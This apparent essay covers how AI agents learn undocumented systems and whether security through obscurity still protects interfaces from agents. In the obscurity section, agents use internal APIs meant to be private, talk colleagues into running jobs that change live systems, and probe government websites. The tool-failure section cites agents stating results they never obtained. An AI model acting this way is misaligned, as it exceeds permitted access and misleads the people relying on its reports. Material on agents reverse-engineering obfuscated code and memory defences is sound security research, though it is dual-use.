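To test agents on systems they cannot recognise, researchers build small worlds with their own rules. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, made 43 of them, a collection they call AutumnBench. Each world is a grid of coloured squares in which objects move and change according to hidden rules. The player can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. At first there is no goal and no score, and the player explores for as long as it likes. It then faces one of three tests:

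- choose, from six options, what a hidden part of the last picture in a sequence contains;
- notice when one of the world's rules changes;
- bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The tests come after the exploration, so a player cannot pass them by repeating moves that happened to earn points. It must have learned the rules well enough to predict something new.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better in every world and on every kind of test. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, and each model had only one attempt. People also saw a moving picture, while the models read lists of colour names.

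Resets made up about 12.5% of people's actions and waiting another 12.5%. No model spent more than 7% of its actions on the two together, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. This looks like a controlled experiment, in which the player returns to the same start and changes one thing, although Warrier and colleagues did not test whether the resets caused people's better scores. Even when the models recognised that new evidence contradicted their first rule, they often still used it in their answers.

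### ARC-AGI-3

Newer models have closed most of this gap, at least on a similar test. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player has up to seven actions and no instructions, so it has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

The scoring rewards economy. If the typical person needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent earns

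min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

for that level. An agent that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 therefore earns only a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and a game's total cannot exceed 100%. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, with *h* the median among those who completed the level.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The later scores come from the foundation's results list.

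| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

Smaller and cheaper models still score near the bottom. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% at best. Whether an agent can cope with wholly unfamiliar software therefore depends heavily on which model it uses.

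Whether the skill fails also depends on what the agent can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. When the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored at most 62.7%. When it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored up to 99.9%. The gap was largest at the second-lowest of six reasoning-effort settings, where the model scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% with its reasoning kept. At the highest setting, with its reasoning kept, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The model could evidently work out the rules in both setups, but with notes alone it lost part of what it had worked out.

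ARC Prize runs these tests on games it has not published, so the models cannot have memorised them, although developers may have trained on similar ones. The games are simpler than most business software. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. Mistakes also matter less in the games because a player can restart a level, while an agent that ships the wrong goods from a warehouse cannot start over.

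### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, reached almost the same scores with older models by changing how the agent records what it learns. Their harness, also called Schema, has the agent write its understanding of a world as a program and keep testing it:

1. The agent writes a program that predicts what will happen after any action.
2. The harness runs the program on every action recorded so far and lists the predictions that were wrong. The agent uses the list to revise the program.
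3. The agent searches inside the program for a series of actions that should reach its goal. This costs no actions in the real world.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it drops the rest of the plan and returns the surprising result to the agent.

In symbols, the program *P* computes

(predicted *oₜ₊₁*, *zₜ₊₁*) = *P*(*zₜ*, *oₜ*, *aₜ*)

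where *oₜ* is what the agent observes at step *t*, *aₜ* is its action and *zₜ* is whatever the program needs to remember from earlier steps. A program passes the second step only if its predictions match every recorded observation. For the inventory service with 57 items, such a program would predict, before the agent asked, that the third page holds 17 records.

A game from DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, resembles an undocumented API more closely than coloured squares do. The agent submits strings of a's, b's, c's and d's, and the game accepts or rejects them, much as a service accepts or rejects the value of a field. In one level, the game accepted "a", and the agent guessed that valid strings end in "a". The game then rejected "ba", so the agent added that they must also start with "a". But the game accepted "ac", which broke that rule. The agent changed its program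 to require more a's than b's and tried three more strings. The game accepted "baa" and "cad" and rejected "abba", as the new rule predicted. After 12 test strings, the agent correctly classified all eight strings in the level's quiz.

The table compares Schema with an ordinary harness running the same model.

| Test | Ordinary harness | Schema | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5 (%) | 58.7 | 99.2 | 100 |
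| DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra (games won of 21) | 18.0 | 20.3 | 21 |
| MazeBench, GPT-6 Astra (gems found of 100) | 23 | 30 | 29 |

The DiG-bench figures are averages of three runs at maximum effort. In MazeBench, a large three-dimensional maze, the two agents had each taken 20,673 actions. The Schema agent later reached 33 gems.

"Human level" means something different in each row. On ARC-AGI-3, Schema with Claude Fable 5 finished all 25 public games with 57% of the actions in the human baseline. The model could not have memorized the games, because its training data ended in January 2026, before their release. On DiG-bench, for each game, at least one person won on the first attempt, but a typical person might not win them all. The MazeBench figure is the median for the 50 best human players, the best of whom found 80 gems.

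### Why prose notes fall short

Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema one at a time. They used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most actions.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9 |
| No testing against past actions | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No checks while acting | 52.4 |

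Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. Even when prose states a rule correctly, the model can still have to work out the consequences each time. In one level, the agent had to move and turn pieces until all their connectors met. With prose notes, the agent kept going back over how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions. With a program, it could list the possible arrangements and discard those that broke the rules, and it took 279 actions.

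Notes written in prose can't be run against past observations, so a new note can contradict an old observation without anyone noticing. The same can happen with a program if the agent does not test it against those observations. In a game about reflections, an agent that skipped this testing changed its program to fix a fault on the third level. The new version got 15 of 16 recorded moves from the first level wrong, although the old version had got all 16 right.

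Notes also grow faster than programs. After about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, the agent's program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that kept prose notes had 6,133 lines of them. Early on, the agent learned a rule for sliding on ice, where the player keeps moving until something stops it, and stored it in the program. It used the rule about 25,000 actions later in a different icy room. By then the harness had shortened the agent's prompt at least 20 times to make space. A prose note might have lost details in that process, just as the written descriptions in Patel and colleagues' study lost the "#" that order numbers needed.

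The largest loss, however, came from removing the checks made while the agent acts. That version still had a program, but it did worse than the one with prose notes. In one game, yellow stations refill the player's energy but work only once, and the agent's program treated them as reusable. The station disappeared after the first of 43 planned actions, contradicting the program, but the agent carried out the other 42 anyway and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a mismatch that should have stopped the plan. Ten games are too few to rank the parts reliably, but much of a program's value seems to come from making predictions exact enough for software to check. Without those checks, a wrong program can mislead an agent more than vague notes would.

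### A price wrong by a factor of 100

All these worlds show the agent its mistakes sooner or later, because a wrong rule leads to a wrong prediction. A misread unit may never do so. In an invented case, a company's agent buys office chairs from a Japanese supplier, whose API lists three models:

```
[ {"model": "A", "price": 24800, "currency": "JPY"},
  {"model": "B", "price": 19800, "currency": "JPY"},
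  {"model": "C", "price": 31500, "currency": "JPY"} ]
```

These prices are in whole yen, since the yen has no smaller unit in use. Like the agent that had to interpret `amount`, this one knows that many services give prices in hundredths, so it reads these as 248, 198 and 315 yen. It orders 40 of the cheapest chair. The order costs 792,000 yen, but the agent calculates 7,920. It therefore doesn't request the manager's approval that the company requires for purchases above 100,000 yen. The supplier accepts the order with code 200.

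If the agent wrongly divides every price by 100, it could check its work thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The order of the prices doesn't change, so the cheapest chair is still the cheapest. The supplier's total, also divided by 100, still matches the agent's sum. Repeating the request returns the same numbers. Schema's checks would not help, because a program can predict that the next reply will contain 19800 without assuming anything about what 19800 means.

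To find the mistake, the agent has to compare a price with something outside the service, such as an old invoice or the price of an ordinary chair. No new office chair costs 198 yen, which is less than two US dollars. A capable model that looked at the figure would probably notice, but an agent that wrote a script to process ten thousand orders might never look at a price.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools for agents, defines a silent failure by three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is incomplete, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately warns the agent or the user. The chairs meet all three conditions.

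### How often do agents notice?

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much agents depend on error messages. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, worked through 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most runs, a program between the agent and its tools caused one fault. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the reply contained a plausible mistake, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list that lacked an item.

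The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where Kraishan had changed nothing. Some of those reports were about real errors in the simulated services, such as a failed login.

Reasoning models recovered from faults about as well as ordinary models from the same families. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their plans 10.4 points more often. Adding an instruction to check every result did not change how often agents noticed faults.

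The wrong values had no clear effect on whether the agents left files, bookings and accounts in the right final state. But this measure does not cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that reports a false account balance without changing the account would still pass.

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found more damage in a test based on real business processes. It replayed nine e-commerce workflows from an industrial platform, each up to a chosen step, where the agent received the correct value, an open failure or a plausible wrong value and then continued by itself. In one example, a tool that summarises a user's interests returns "blockchain" for someone who watches local football, because one of the videos mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens. Across ten models, wrong values cut the success rate roughly in half and consistently did more harm than open failures.

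Many agents did not recognise that the value might be wrong. Some recognised the problem but did not fetch the value again, and others fetched the right value but did not use it in their answer. When Zhang and colleagues added a component that checked the agent's information, the agents noticed possible errors and refetched more often, but their final success rate improved only a little.

An agent's first encounter with a bad value seems to matter most. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with faulty tools ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the bad data when it first saw it, before it had retried anything or drifted from its goal.

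A misread unit is probably harder to correct than the faults in these experiments. Kraishan's fault occurred once per run, and the agents in *RITE* could often get the right value by asking its source again. In the chair example, the supplier's number was already correct, so requesting it again can't fix the agent's misreading.

### Familiar tools under new names

The effect of misleading familiarity is easiest to measure when an agent chooses a tool. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 requests, each with a list of tools that included the right one, and altered the lists in five ways. For example, they renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` but kept its description and arguments. The table gives the percentage of wrong calls.

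| Change to the tool list | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| New tool name | 31.4 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 19.6 |
| New description | 14.6 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| New argument names | 27.8 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| All three | 39.1 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| Similar-sounding tools added | 20.3 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |

The two rows with new argument names include calls with wrong arguments as well as wrong choices of tool, while the other rows include only wrong choices of tool. Renaming one tool made GPT-6.1 Sol five times as likely to choose the wrong tool, so the small models in earlier studies are not the only ones that rely on familiar names. The models ran without their extended reasoning, so they may have made more errors than they would in normal use.

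Qi and colleagues traced these errors to the model's prior preference for certain tools. They gave each of six older or smaller models the same request ten times without a list of tools and counted how often its favourite tool came up. They then provided a list that replaced the favourite with an equivalent under another name. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 18.3% of the time on the fifth of requests where its preference was weakest, and 79.0% of the time where it was strongest. When the list contained the favourite, the error rate stayed between about 5% and 6%, however strong the preference.

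Five existing methods for reducing false tool calls lowered the error rate on ordinary lists by 8 points on average, but raised it by a total of 13.5 points across the five altered lists. Qi and colleagues call this "hallucination escape", because the errors move to conditions the developers did not test. The methods had mostly strengthened the models' existing preferences.

EscapeGuard looks for signs inside the model that its preference conflicts with the list of tools it was given. When it finds a conflict, it makes the model give more weight to the tool descriptions. When a tool had been renamed, EscapeGuard reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 50.4% to 8.6%.

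Many of the errors EscapeGuard prevents would soon show up anyway. A call to a tool that does not exist produces an error, and an agent running in a loop can then check the list again. Wrong values are more dangerous, and EscapeGuard hardly affects them. In a further test, the researchers changed how a tool takes its input, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and stated the change in the tool's description. Among calls to the right tool, the share with a wrong value fell only from 12.8% to 12.1%. Changes of units left the most errors of the four kinds of change they tried. A service that expects Fahrenheit will usually accept a value of 20 without returning an error, even if the agent meant 20°C.

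### Can an agent work out what a business means?

In *Agents Don't Magically Understand Your API*, Kin Lane (2026), who writes about API design, argues that some of what an agent needs is not in the interface. Lane compares an agent to a newly hired engineer. Both have to guess at inconsistent field names and run into undocumented required parameters, but the engineer can ask "the one person who still remembers" how the billing system works. Lane writes that an agent "cannot intuit intent from an endpoint", and that it confidently makes a wrong assumption and repeats it over a thousand calls before anybody notices.

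The claim about intent is too strong if taken literally. Agents now work out the purpose of games that come without instructions, and the agent in the string game found a rule that nobody had told it. If a rule affects how a system responds, a strong agent with enough safe attempts has a good chance of finding it. But requests can't reveal a rule that doesn't affect the responses. As with the `amount` field, a reply is evidence only if it is more likely under one reading than another. If two readings predict the same reply to every possible request, no number of requests will change the agent's prior odds between them.

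Business meaning includes both kinds of rule, along with many that fall in between. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the agent needs to know | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A login expires after ten minutes | A call fails after that time |
| Prices are in whole yen | What such products usually cost |
| An "active" customer has ordered within the past year | A comparison of customer records with order dates |
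| A monthly total leaves out cancelled orders | The individual orders, if the agent can see them |
| Stock figures from one warehouse are a day old | A second source with times attached |
| One customer's orders need a lawyer's approval | A written rule or a colleague |

The agent can learn about the expired login by using the service. The yen prices require general knowledge, which language models have in abundance. "Active" customers and monthly totals require access to other records and a reason to compare them. Zhang and colleagues listed outdated values among the types of silent error in *RITE* but left them out of the test, because an agent cannot recognise such a value without evidence from another time. The lawyer's approval may exist only in an email or in somebody's memory. If the service accepts the customer's orders like any others, the agent cannot discover the rule by sending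 requests.

Lane's objection therefore holds for fewer cases than the essay suggests, but they include some of the most damaging ones. Lane's warning about speed also fits the measurements, since agents often accept plausible wrong values, and a script can apply one misreading to every record in a database. Lane's comparison with people is less well supported. Lane writes that a person would feel the friction of a confusing endpoint and slow down, but also that the agent did exactly what a new engineer would have done. The studies by Kraishan and by Zhang and colleagues tested only models, so they cannot show whether a person would have caught more of the wrong values.

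Lane proposes writing this knowledge down in a form that machines can read. If an agent can't infer a rule from any reply, it can learn the rule only from such a record or by asking someone. Even then, the agent may still fail to apply it. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the descriptions stated how the input had changed, but Llama 3.1 8B still sent a wrong value in about one in eight of its calls to the right tool.

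## Does keeping an interface secret still protect it?

Most of an interface's design affects its replies, so an agent that can keep sending requests has a good chance of working out the design. That is a problem for owners who rely on outsiders not knowing it. For example, a company might leave an endpoint without a login because outsiders aren't supposed to know its address, or sell a controller that obeys any command written in the company's unpublished format. Security specialists call this reliance on secrecy "security through obscurity", and the best-known objection to it dates from 1883.

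### Secret keys and secret designs

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

When Kerckhoffs wrote about secrecy, he meant the secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries and devices that make up a system, not of its key. He reasoned that if an army's messages depend on a secret dictionary and many officers carry a copy, the enemy may capture one in any battle, and commanders cannot change the system whenever they like. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in military schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

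Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, applies this to any security system: each secret can fail, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon condensed Kerckhoffs' principle to "the enemy knows the system". An owner may still keep a design secret, but the system must stay safe if somebody learns it.

Suppose a wholesaler runs an ordering API for 400 customers, and each customer's program identifies itself with an access token, a long random string that works like a key. If one token leaks, the wholesaler cancels it and issues another, and the other 399 customers are unaffected. If the service instead has no tokens and relies on outsiders not knowing how to write a request, one leak of the request format exposes every account. To restore secrecy, the wholesaler has to design a new format and get all 400 customers to rewrite their programs, and any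 of them could leak the new format too.

Agents also make secret designs easier to guess, but not secret keys. Designs follow conventions that agents have learned, so an agent can guess that a wholesaler's service probably has an endpoint with "orders" in its name. A token made of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values, and a program that tried a billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the right one. More capable models guess designs more accurately, but they have no advantage with a random token unless somebody has left it where they can read it.

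### The case for obscurity, in dollars

Defenders of obscurity argue that many attackers will not spend the time and money needed to understand a hidden design, even if a determined outsider eventually will. Venture in Security's *How AI is actually remaking security* (2026) argues that companies have long relied on obscurity while officially condemning it. Attackers had limited staff and attention, so they never found many of the weaknesses they could have exploited.

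In symbols, an attack pays if

*V* > *A* + *U*

where *V* is what the target is worth to the attacker, *A* is the cost of the attack once the attacker understands the system, and *U* is the cost of understanding it. Take an invented target worth $5,000 that costs $1,000 to attack. If understanding it takes a specialist $8,000 worth of work, the attacker spends $9,000 to gain $5,000 and does better to leave it alone. If an agent can do the same work for $200, the attacker spends $1,200 and makes $3,800. Nothing about the target has changed. It was safe only while *U* stayed above $4,000.

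Hidden designs also lose their protection when many systems share them, because an attacker needs to understand the design only once.

| Cost of understanding the design | Profit from one system | Profit from three systems with the same design |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 |
| $200 | $3,800 | $11,800 |

When studying a design by hand cost $8,000, one used in three places was worth attacking even without an agent, but one used in a single place was not. Agents therefore make the most difference to one-off systems, such as software that a company wrote for itself, which were seldom worth a specialist's time. In this example, an attacker can now have an agent study 40 of these systems for the price of studying one by hand.

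Delaying an intruder is useful in itself because it gives defenders more time to notice them. Suppose a company's monitoring has a 5% chance each day of catching someone exploring its systems. An intruder who needs 30 days to understand them has a 79% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95³⁰). If an agent shortens the work to one day, the chance falls to 5%, although an agent that makes a month's worth of requests in a day may be more conspicuous. Delay doesn't make detection more likely if the attacker can study a copy of the software elsewhere, because the company can't observe that work.

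Kerckhoffs rejected the argument that a cipher need only delay the enemy. Some officers held that three or four hours was enough, because wartime orders soon lose their importance. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later message in the same key. Similarly, keeping an interface secret protects it only until the first attacker understands it.

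Owners can also easily misjudge *U*. Kerckhoffs describes a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry one Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try decoding the dispatch without it, and the officer succeeded within hours.

### What a disguise costs an agent

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) measures *U* for one kind of obscurity. The researchers took a small program that checks an eight-character password and disguised it with Tigress, an academic tool that makes code hard to read without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover the password by analysing the program without running it. A second copy of the model supervised and stopped attempts that were making no progress. Two of the 22 versions hung, leaving 20.

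| Disguise | Versions | Solved | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 |
| One technique | 6 | 4 | $0.47 to $6.00 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 | $1.08 to $3.85 |
| Several techniques | 7 | 0 | – |

The researchers then applied stronger settings to six of the disguises that Claude had solved, and Claude solved all six again. One cost 4.5 times as much to solve as before, and the others cost 0.8 to 1.5 times as much.

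Obscurity still adds cost, and enough of it stopped this model. But the supervisor gave up on the heaviest disguises after spending roughly $2 to $6 on each, and Elastic Security Labs thinks Claude might have succeeded with a larger budget and some guidance. Spending $6 per file matters to a company that analyses thousands of suspicious files a day, which is the use the researchers had in mind, but it would not deter anyone from a target worth $5,000. The password program was also tiny, and the model is no longer among the strongest. On the much larger programs in SRE-Bench, protection against analysis barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's score.

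During the one-week project, the researchers also had Claude help design new disguises against itself. One of them wrapped the program in 100,000 layers of encryption, and the agent ran out of budget trying to reproduce the decryption in its own slow scripts. This worked because the agent could not run the program, which removes the layers itself when it runs normally. An attacker who could run it would not face the same obstacle.

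The claim in Venture in Security's essay that the cost of investigation is "approaching zero" is therefore too strong as a general statement, and the essay offers no measurements. Its conclusion that obscurity is dead holds for systems worth far more than an agent costs to run. Investigating other systems costs less than it did, but may still cost more than an attacker hopes to gain.

### Adding cost without a secret design

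An owner can make a system harder to study even when the attacker has all of its source code. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that, in 300 recorded runs, agents searching code for security flaws spent 73.8% of their time checking suspected flaws, and checking one took 11.1 times as long as thinking of it. An agent with a fixed budget can't check every suspicion, so each false one it checks leaves less of the budget for real flaws.

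Their system, RedHerring, inserts decoys, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but can never run. A condition that no input satisfies guards each decoy. In one version, the program would reach the dangerous code only if it received a number *x* for which

*x*² ≡ *A* (mod *N*)

meaning that *x*² leaves the same remainder as *A* when divided by *N*. The defender makes *N* by multiplying two large prime numbers and picks an *A* for which no such *x* exists. With small numbers, *N* could be 77, which is 7 × 11, and *A* could be 6. Anyone who knows the factor 7 can quickly confirm that the condition always fails, because a square divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4, never 6. Someone who knows only 77 could still try all the possibilities. With primes of realistic size, trying them all is hopeless, and no efficient method is known for deciding the question without the factors.

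Across 33 open-source projects and five models with equal budgets, the decoys cut the number of real flaws that agents found by 38.7% to 60.4%. When the researchers warned an agent about possible decoys, it searched differently but still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent with the same warning and no decoys. The defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle because its only secrets are the prime numbers, which are different for each decoy. The attacker may know the method and read all the code.

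The gain from decoys is modest compared with how much agents can reduce an attacker's costs. If an agent finds 37.2% fewer flaws for the same money, each flaw costs about 1.6 times as much to find. If it finds 60.4% fewer, each costs about 2.5 times as much. In the invented example, the cost of understanding the target fell by a factor of 40. The decoys make it harder to find flaws in source code, which is a different task from learning how an interface works, and an attacker with a larger budget can check more decoys.

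### Secret defences in memory chips

The most direct test of whether secrecy protects against agents involves DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory. Repeatedly accessing one row of a DRAM chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, a weakness known as Rowhammer. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that attackers can use it to corrupt data or gain access to data they aren't authorised to see. A typical defence watches for rows that a program accesses suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours before any bits change.

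Memory chip makers reveal little about their defences or about which rows are neighbours inside a chip. This secrecy was already failing to protect chips before AI agents arrived. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues note in *Stop! Hammer time* that researchers had bypassed the undisclosed defences despite the makers' assurances. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) worked out the defences in DDR5, the current generation of memory.

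The secrecy also made defence harder. *The Price of Secrecy* (Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, 2022) describes its effect on engineers who build protection into the memory controller, the component that manages a computer's access to its memory. Because they cannot tell which rows of memory are neighbours, they have to assume the worst and intervene after half as many accesses, which wastes time and power. Yet a testing device that costs several thousand dollars can reveal the layout, a small sum given that the result applies to every chip of the same model. The makers hid the layout mainly to keep competitors from copying their designs and customers from comparing their chips, rather than to stop attackers.

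In June 2026, Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues tested whether secrecy still helps against agents (*AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses*). They gave agents full, partial or no knowledge of how each of seven defences worked. The agents had to find sequences of memory accesses that would change bits, make the defence do as much repair work as possible, or hold up the memory controller for as long as possible. The last two would slow a computer down without corrupting anything. Agents reached these goals however much information the researchers withheld. The paper concludes that designers should not count secrecy as a layer of defence.

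All seven defences were underprovisioned, meaning they had too few resources to keep up with every attack. For example, a defence might have too few counters to follow all the rows that an attacker might use. Each defence therefore had a weakness, and agents found it without seeing the design. The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy does not make up for a weak defence, but it does not show that agents can defeat a sound one.

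Success in every condition also doesn't rule out a difference in effort. An agent could need ten times as many attempts without the design and still succeed, and the economic argument for obscurity depends on those extra attempts. They probably matter little for memory chips, since attackers can repeat an experiment on their own chip as often as they like.

### A design for an attacker who knows it

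Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, assume an attacker who knows the defence's algorithm and all of its settings. The only secret is the output of a random number generator, which some defences use to decide when to refresh a memory row's neighbours. Like a key, this output is separate from the design, but it is easier to replace than a key because the generator keeps producing new numbers.

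Taneja and Qureshi examined Sigries, a Rowhammer defence that Microsoft uses in its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor. Sigries has an underprovisioned tracker and switches to random refreshing when the tracker can't keep up. Microsoft had published the design in detail, which they say nobody had done before for a Rowhammer defence in commercial use. They found a flaw in how Sigries combines tracking with random refreshing. By their estimate, an attack could make Sigries fail in about a second, while random refreshing alone would last 13 years on average before failing.

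Microsoft had not disclosed the settings, so the two researchers had to infer them, and the one-second estimate depends on those guesses. They still found the flaw without knowing the settings, and they propose two replacements. One still needs random numbers, while the other uses no secrets and should stay safe even against an attacker who can predict everything it will do.

There is still an argument for secrecy, because the paper that let outsiders find the flaw is also available to attackers while the processors are in service. But if agents can find such flaws without the design, secrecy mainly keeps out the reviewers who would have reported them. The timing matters more for hardware than for most software. Large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory from retired servers, so Taneja and Qureshi expect some of today's vulnerable chips to stay in use for more than a decade. Like the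 army conventions Kerckhoffs complained about, these chips cannot be changed at will.

### When nobody is attacking

The argument about effort assumes an outsider who weighs it against the reward, but agents also find private interfaces while doing ordinary work. In May 2026, an engineer who maintains shared software at a fast-growing company described an audit of the company's code, which found other teams' programs calling APIs that the engineer's team had meant to keep private. AI had written much of the code that made those calls.

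Some of these APIs were meant for a few partner teams, but their access lists were too coarse to keep other teams out. The rest were private until someone changed a single setting in the company's build system, a change that looks harmless and is easy to miss in a long code review. People had seldom used such interfaces because they didn't know about them or knew they shouldn't use them. A coding agent that searches all of a company's code for a way to finish its task will find them, and may have no information that it shouldn't use them.

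None of the code the audit found was technically wrong, and nobody meant any harm. But when the owners later change an interface they believe nobody else uses, they break other teams' programs. The engineer also reported that agents had found internal jobs that could change live systems and had convinced colleagues to run them.

This is one person's account, and it gives no counts. AI now writes most of the code at that company, so much of the offending code would probably be AI-written even if agents were no more likely than people to misuse an API. The account does establish that whoever finds a hidden interface need not be an attacker. The calculation that protected the $5,000 target doesn't apply to an agent that is already reading the code for its task, because finding the interface takes no extra work and the agent doesn't need to expect a profit.

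In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents apparently working on ordinary data tasks had probed government sites, but they identified no case in which agents reached non-public information.

### Web services and industrial systems

How far this evidence applies to other systems depends mainly on whether an attacker can study the design without the owner seeing, and on how soon the owner can change it.

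| System | Study out of the owner's sight | Time to change the design |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chip | Yes, after buying one | A decade or more, until the chip leaves service |
| Program sold without source code | Yes, on the attacker's own computer | Until users install an update |
| Company's internal API | Often, for anyone with access to the code | Days to months |
| Web service | Mostly not, since requests reach the owner | Days, or longer if many clients depend on it |
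| Industrial equipment | Yes for a model on sale, mostly not for one plant's settings | Years |

Memory chips are close to the worst case for keeping a design secret. An agent can run unlimited experiments, each result is exact because a bit has either changed or not, and the design stays the same for years. Programs sold without source code are nearly as exposed, and the SRE-Bench results suggest that the best agents can understand most of them. The finding about Rowhammer probably applies to such programs almost as fully.

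The finding about chips carries over less well to web services. Every request passes through the owner's computers, where the owner can record, limit or refuse it, and the replies may contain only "bad request". Some tests may overstate how exposed web services are. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, found that models solved nine of ten challenges, but each challenge had a hidden marker that let an agent know when it had succeeded. Irregular points out that real systems offer no such clear signal and that results there would probably contain more false leads. An agent probing a real service may also get only one attempt before the owner blocks it, while an agent probing a chip can keep trying.

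Obscurity can therefore still protect a web service for a while, provided that somebody is monitoring the service. It helps little if the same design is visible elsewhere. A service with a mobile app distributes a program containing the code for every request the app needs, and anyone can study that program in private. The experience of the company with the audit applies wherever an organisation gives agents its code and its employees' access rights, but it is weak evidence about outsiders, who have neither.

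Industrial systems combine the two situations. Many plants buy their controllers and gateways from a catalogue, and an attacker can do the same or read the manual. The intruder's agent at the Mexican water utility recognised such a gateway within hours, so obscurity gave it almost no protection, although the attempts to get through it failed. The details of a particular plant are harder to learn. A reply may contain the number 62 without showing which pump it belongs to or what changing it would do, and experimenting on a running plant may set off an alarm. Keeping these details secret probably still slows an attacker, but it also slows the plant's own staff if nobody has written them down.

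Evidence from 2026 is a poor basis for assuming that secrecy will keep protecting interfaces. An owner can quickly rewrite a web service if agents improve, but industrial equipment often runs for decades. A design installed in a plant now that relies mainly on secrecy has to withstand the agents of the 2040s.

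## What can owners of undocumented systems do?

An owner who stops relying on secrecy needs protection that works even when every caller has a full description of the interface. *Security by Obscurity and the Agent Reading Your Wiki* (2026), an essay on the personal blog tianpan.co, suggests asking whether each endpoint would still be safe if its address appeared in the public documentation.

The essay's example is an internal endpoint, in use since 2016, that can reissue a refund. It requires a token, but any internal service can create one, because the designers assumed that only people who already knew of the endpoint would call it. A colleague then connects an agent to the company wiki, and a junior engineer asks it how refunds work. The agent pieces together a description of the endpoint, including the token type and a sample request, from a 2018 diagram, an exported chat and an unfinished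 incident report. The essay presents this as a typical case, not a documented incident, but it is useful for working out which controls were missing.

### Controls that work on a known interface

The refund endpoint authenticates callers poorly because any service can create a token, so the token doesn't show which service sent the request. The owner should give each service its own credential, as the wholesaler did with its customers' tokens.

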